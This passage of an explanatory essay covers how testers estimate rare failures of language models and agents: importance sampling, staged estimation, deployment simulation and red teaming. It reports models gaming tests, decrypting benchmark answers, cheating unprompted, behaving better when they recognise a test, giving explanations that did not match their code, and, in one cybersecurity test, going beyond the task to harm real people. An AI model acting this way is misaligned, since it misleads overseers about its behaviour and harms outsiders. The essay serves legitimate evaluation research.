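Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of particular harmful words from the model's token probabilities, which let them measure such small values. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and this rose to 86 per cent for misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

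The remaining forecasts could be badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been far larger. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues also point out that a line fitted to ten requests depends heavily on which requests happened to be in the test set.

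Agents are also harder to test because they can make the same mistake through many texts and after many tool results. Measuring each request's elicitation probability by repetition would take a huge number of runs. A tester with access to token probabilities could instead measure them at a single choice point. For the refund agent, this would mean recording the context after the order lookup for 1,000 customers, calculating the probability of an immediate payment in each, and extending the line from the ten highest. Nobody appears to have tried this on an agent.

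### Making the failure more common

Importance sampling makes a failure more common on purpose and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of a request x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. The failure rate in ordinary use is

P(failure) = E<sub>x∼p</sub>[F(x)] = E<sub>x∼q</sub>[F(x) · p(x)/q(x)],

where F(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and E is the average over requests drawn from p or q. Each failure in the test therefore counts with the weight p(x)/q(x).

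Suppose that the shop has repaired its refund agent, but one request in 10,000 concerns an order that the customer has already cancelled. On these requests, the agent still pays without checking the policy in 1 per cent of runs. It never does so on other requests, so its overall failure rate is one in a million. The tester makes half of the test requests about cancelled orders and does 2,000 runs. About 1,000 runs involve a cancelled order, and about ten of them fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is

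10 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.000001.

These 2,000 runs give the right answer, whereas three million ordinary runs would produce only about three failures. But the tester had to already suspect cancelled orders and know how common they are.

A tester who controls the sampler can apply the same method to the agent's choices. The weight of a run is then the product of the ratios at every step, and it can vary widely between runs. Suppose an agent deviates from its usual choice at one step in ten, and the tester raises this to one in five. Over 30 steps, a run with no deviations counts about 130 times as much as a run with six, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

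Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried importance sampling on models small enough to check the results. They fed random token sequences to models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was that a particular token was the model's most probable next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran more than four billion random inputs for each model and type of input, and they picked events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each method about 65,000 model calls. Ordinary sampling would usually have missed the event with that many calls.

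Importance sampling generally gave the best estimates. It used the model's gradients to favour inputs likely to trigger the event. These gradients show how changing an input token would affect the target token's score. Wu and Hilton also tested a method that splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, so n inputs yield n<sup>2</sup> artificial combinations. This method was less accurate, but it doesn't search for a triggering input. They remain interested in such methods because importance sampling will probably return zero when triggering inputs are hard to find.

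*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. A tester could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats the two parts of the activations as independent when they may not be.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

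Parulekar and Liu instead divide a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can be divided into six stages, with one case in ten passing each stage. Their method keeps the activations that come closest to triggering the target token, varies them, and repeats this until some trigger it. Multiplying the shares that pass each stage gives the estimated probability.

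When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this was better than recombination on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A tester who fears a catastrophe may reasonably prefer recombination, but one with few people to investigate alarms may not.

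The methods described so far mostly need access to the model's internals or its token probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use stages on models that they can reach only through an API. One behaviour they study is an excessively long response, for example of 20,000 tokens or more. Their tool, RareTrap, works as follows:

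1. Generate 1,000 random prompts, run the model on each, and measure the length of every response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses. The shortest of these responses sets the threshold for the next stage.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts, accepting a change only if the new response still reaches the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 responses reach 20,000 tokens.
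5. Multiply the share of responses that reached 20,000 tokens by 0.1 for each completed stage.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to reason at length, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5 per cent of the responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 model calls, and ordinary sampling would have produced about one such response in that many calls. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3 per cent after 1,900 calls. Ordinary sampling would have produced about 25 long responses in that many calls, so using stages helped little.

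Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates against ordinary sampling and found close agreement, but they don't claim accuracy for much rarer events. Their prompts are 40-token strings built from another model's vocabulary, not requests a customer would send. Changing the model that supplied the vocabulary changed some estimates by as much as a factor of 100. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models, not as failure rates in actual use.

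Stages also require a measure of how close a run came to failing. Response length provides one, but the refund agent either checks the policy or doesn't, so a tester would need a substitute, such as the probability the model assigned to paying immediately.

### Finding a bug and estimating its rate

PCT also replaces the ordinary distribution with an artificial one. Its guarantee covers every bug of a given depth, including bugs the tester doesn't suspect, but it doesn't measure how often such a bug occurs in use.

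Importance sampling estimates the failure rate in use, but it can miss failures that rarely occur under its test distribution. Suppose the repaired refund agent also fails on one in 100,000 requests unrelated to cancelled orders, so that its true failure rate is about 11 in a million. The 1,000 test runs on such requests have a 99 per cent chance of showing no failure, in which case the tester would still report about one in a million. In the other 1 per cent of cases, a single failure has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to roughly one in 1,000. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but it is far too low in nearly all of them.

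PCT can offer its guarantee because a program has a known number of threads and a limited number of steps. But there is no list of the requests on which an agent might fail, so a tester can't sample requests in a way that gives every kind of failure a minimum chance of appearing.

### Requests that the tests leave out

A developer could run the repaired agent a million times on one ordinary request and never see its fault with cancelled orders. Repeating a prompt measures how the agent's choices vary on that prompt, and neither the 3/n bound nor the Good-Turing estimate of unseen paths applies to other requests. Similarly, repeated runs in one environment don't show how the agent would behave in another. In an account of its safeguards for long-running agents, OpenAI says that tests should match both the mix and the length of runs in real use.

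Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, test a new model on recent ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next response. Another model grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad responses as a forecast, which they check after the new model's release by grading real conversations in the same way.

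OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The method was most useful when behaviour changed a lot. It correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, were right in seven.

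The assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor was harder to beat. The simulation gave the better forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, although it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

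To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests better engineering could improve the forecasts considerably.

Agents are harder to simulate because their runs depend on tools. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. The imitating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model, asked to pick the real run out of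 each pair, chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked the additional information, the figure fell to 11.6 per cent.

Deployment simulation still relies on repeated sampling, so it too can miss rare behaviours. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. Even that wouldn't cover new uses, because old conversations contain no requests for things that earlier models couldn't do.

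Outside researchers can seldom see a company's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Public data may therefore be good enough for rough comparisons between models, at least for chat.

### Looking for failures directly

Developers also search for failures through red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave, and through auditing agents, AI systems that set up situations likely to provoke misbehaviour. These directed searches can find failures that would almost never appear in a random sample of requests. Eshra and colleagues point out that they don't show how probable a failure is, because they keep shifting towards prompts that cause it. If 50 of 1,000 adversarial prompts make the refund agent pay wrongly, 5 per cent is the failure rate for those prompts,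 not for requests from the shop's customers.

One failing schedule is reason enough to fix a threaded program. But almost every agent fails on some run, so its developer needs to know which failures are likely or harmful enough to deserve attention. The frequency of a failure in ordinary use doesn't show how often an attacker could cause it. A fault that honest customers trigger once in a million requests can happen every time for an attacker who knows the right wording.

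The two approaches can work together. If red teaming reveals the fault with cancelled orders, the shop can count how many customers ask about such orders, then run the agent repeatedly on their requests to measure how often it fails. The shop then has both numbers it needs for importance sampling.

### Agents that suspect a test

Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues collected runs of GPT-5.2 from several sources and had the same model judge, in a separate session, whether each run was a test. They also measured how often the original runs contained reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

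| Source of the runs | Judged to be a test | Contained reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |

Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Simulations based on real conversations remove most of these clues.

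Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 links awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. But cheema points out that the documentation gives little or no indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

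The available experiments give mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small test and calls it very tentative. With one added line telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent without it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more when researchers suppressed some internal features associated with fake or suspicious content.

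Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern when they compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

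As with a Heisenbug, observing a test-aware agent can change the result. A debugger disturbs the timing of threads regardless of what the programmer hopes to find, whereas an agent responds to clues in its context, and its guess about the purpose of the run can matter more than the test itself. A controlled scheduler can reproduce a Heisenbug by repeating the schedule, but replaying an agent's recorded responses shows only what it did in the test.

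More runs don't correct this kind of error. If Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs in real use but only 7 per cent of runs in recognisable tests, a thousand test runs would give an estimate of about 7 per cent, roughly a fifth of the rate in real use, with a margin of error of less than two points.

Conversely, a developer may dismiss bad behaviour as play-acting if the model could recognise the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to consider this after a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

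Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers conclude that testers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. This seems right, since the model's belief was wrong in the original incident and the harm still happened.

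### Harmful steps in successful runs

A grader that checked only whether Mythos 5 had retrieved the data would not have recorded the harm to outsiders, however many runs it graded. The harm occurred at a rate of 9 in 43, so even five runs have a 69 per cent chance of including at least one case. Similarly, a grader that checks only the amount refunded will miss runs in which the refund agent skips the policy check but still pays the right amount.

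A correct result can also come from the wrong method, so successful cheating raises the pass rate. BrowseComp is a benchmark that measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A grader that compares answers would count these cases as successes, although they are not evidence that the model can find the information. The news site The Decoder reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, models cheated unprompted in 7.8 per cent of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1 per cent (GPT-5.4).

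The usual response is to grade the whole trajectory, which worked well in Mohammadi's simulated support desk. OpenAI adds that checking each action separately isn't enough, because a series of permitted actions can lead to a harmful outcome. It therefore monitors where the whole sequence is leading.

A grader that reads trajectories makes mistakes, and these matter more as failures become rarer. Mohammadi's grader flagged none of 100 clean runs. By the 3/n rule, that is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3 per cent. At that rate, a million runs could produce 30,000 false alarms, along with about one real failure of a kind that occurs once in a million runs.

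People who review flagged runs can also be misled. When a grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them and at first suspected errors in the grader, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in those explanations differed from those in the model's code.
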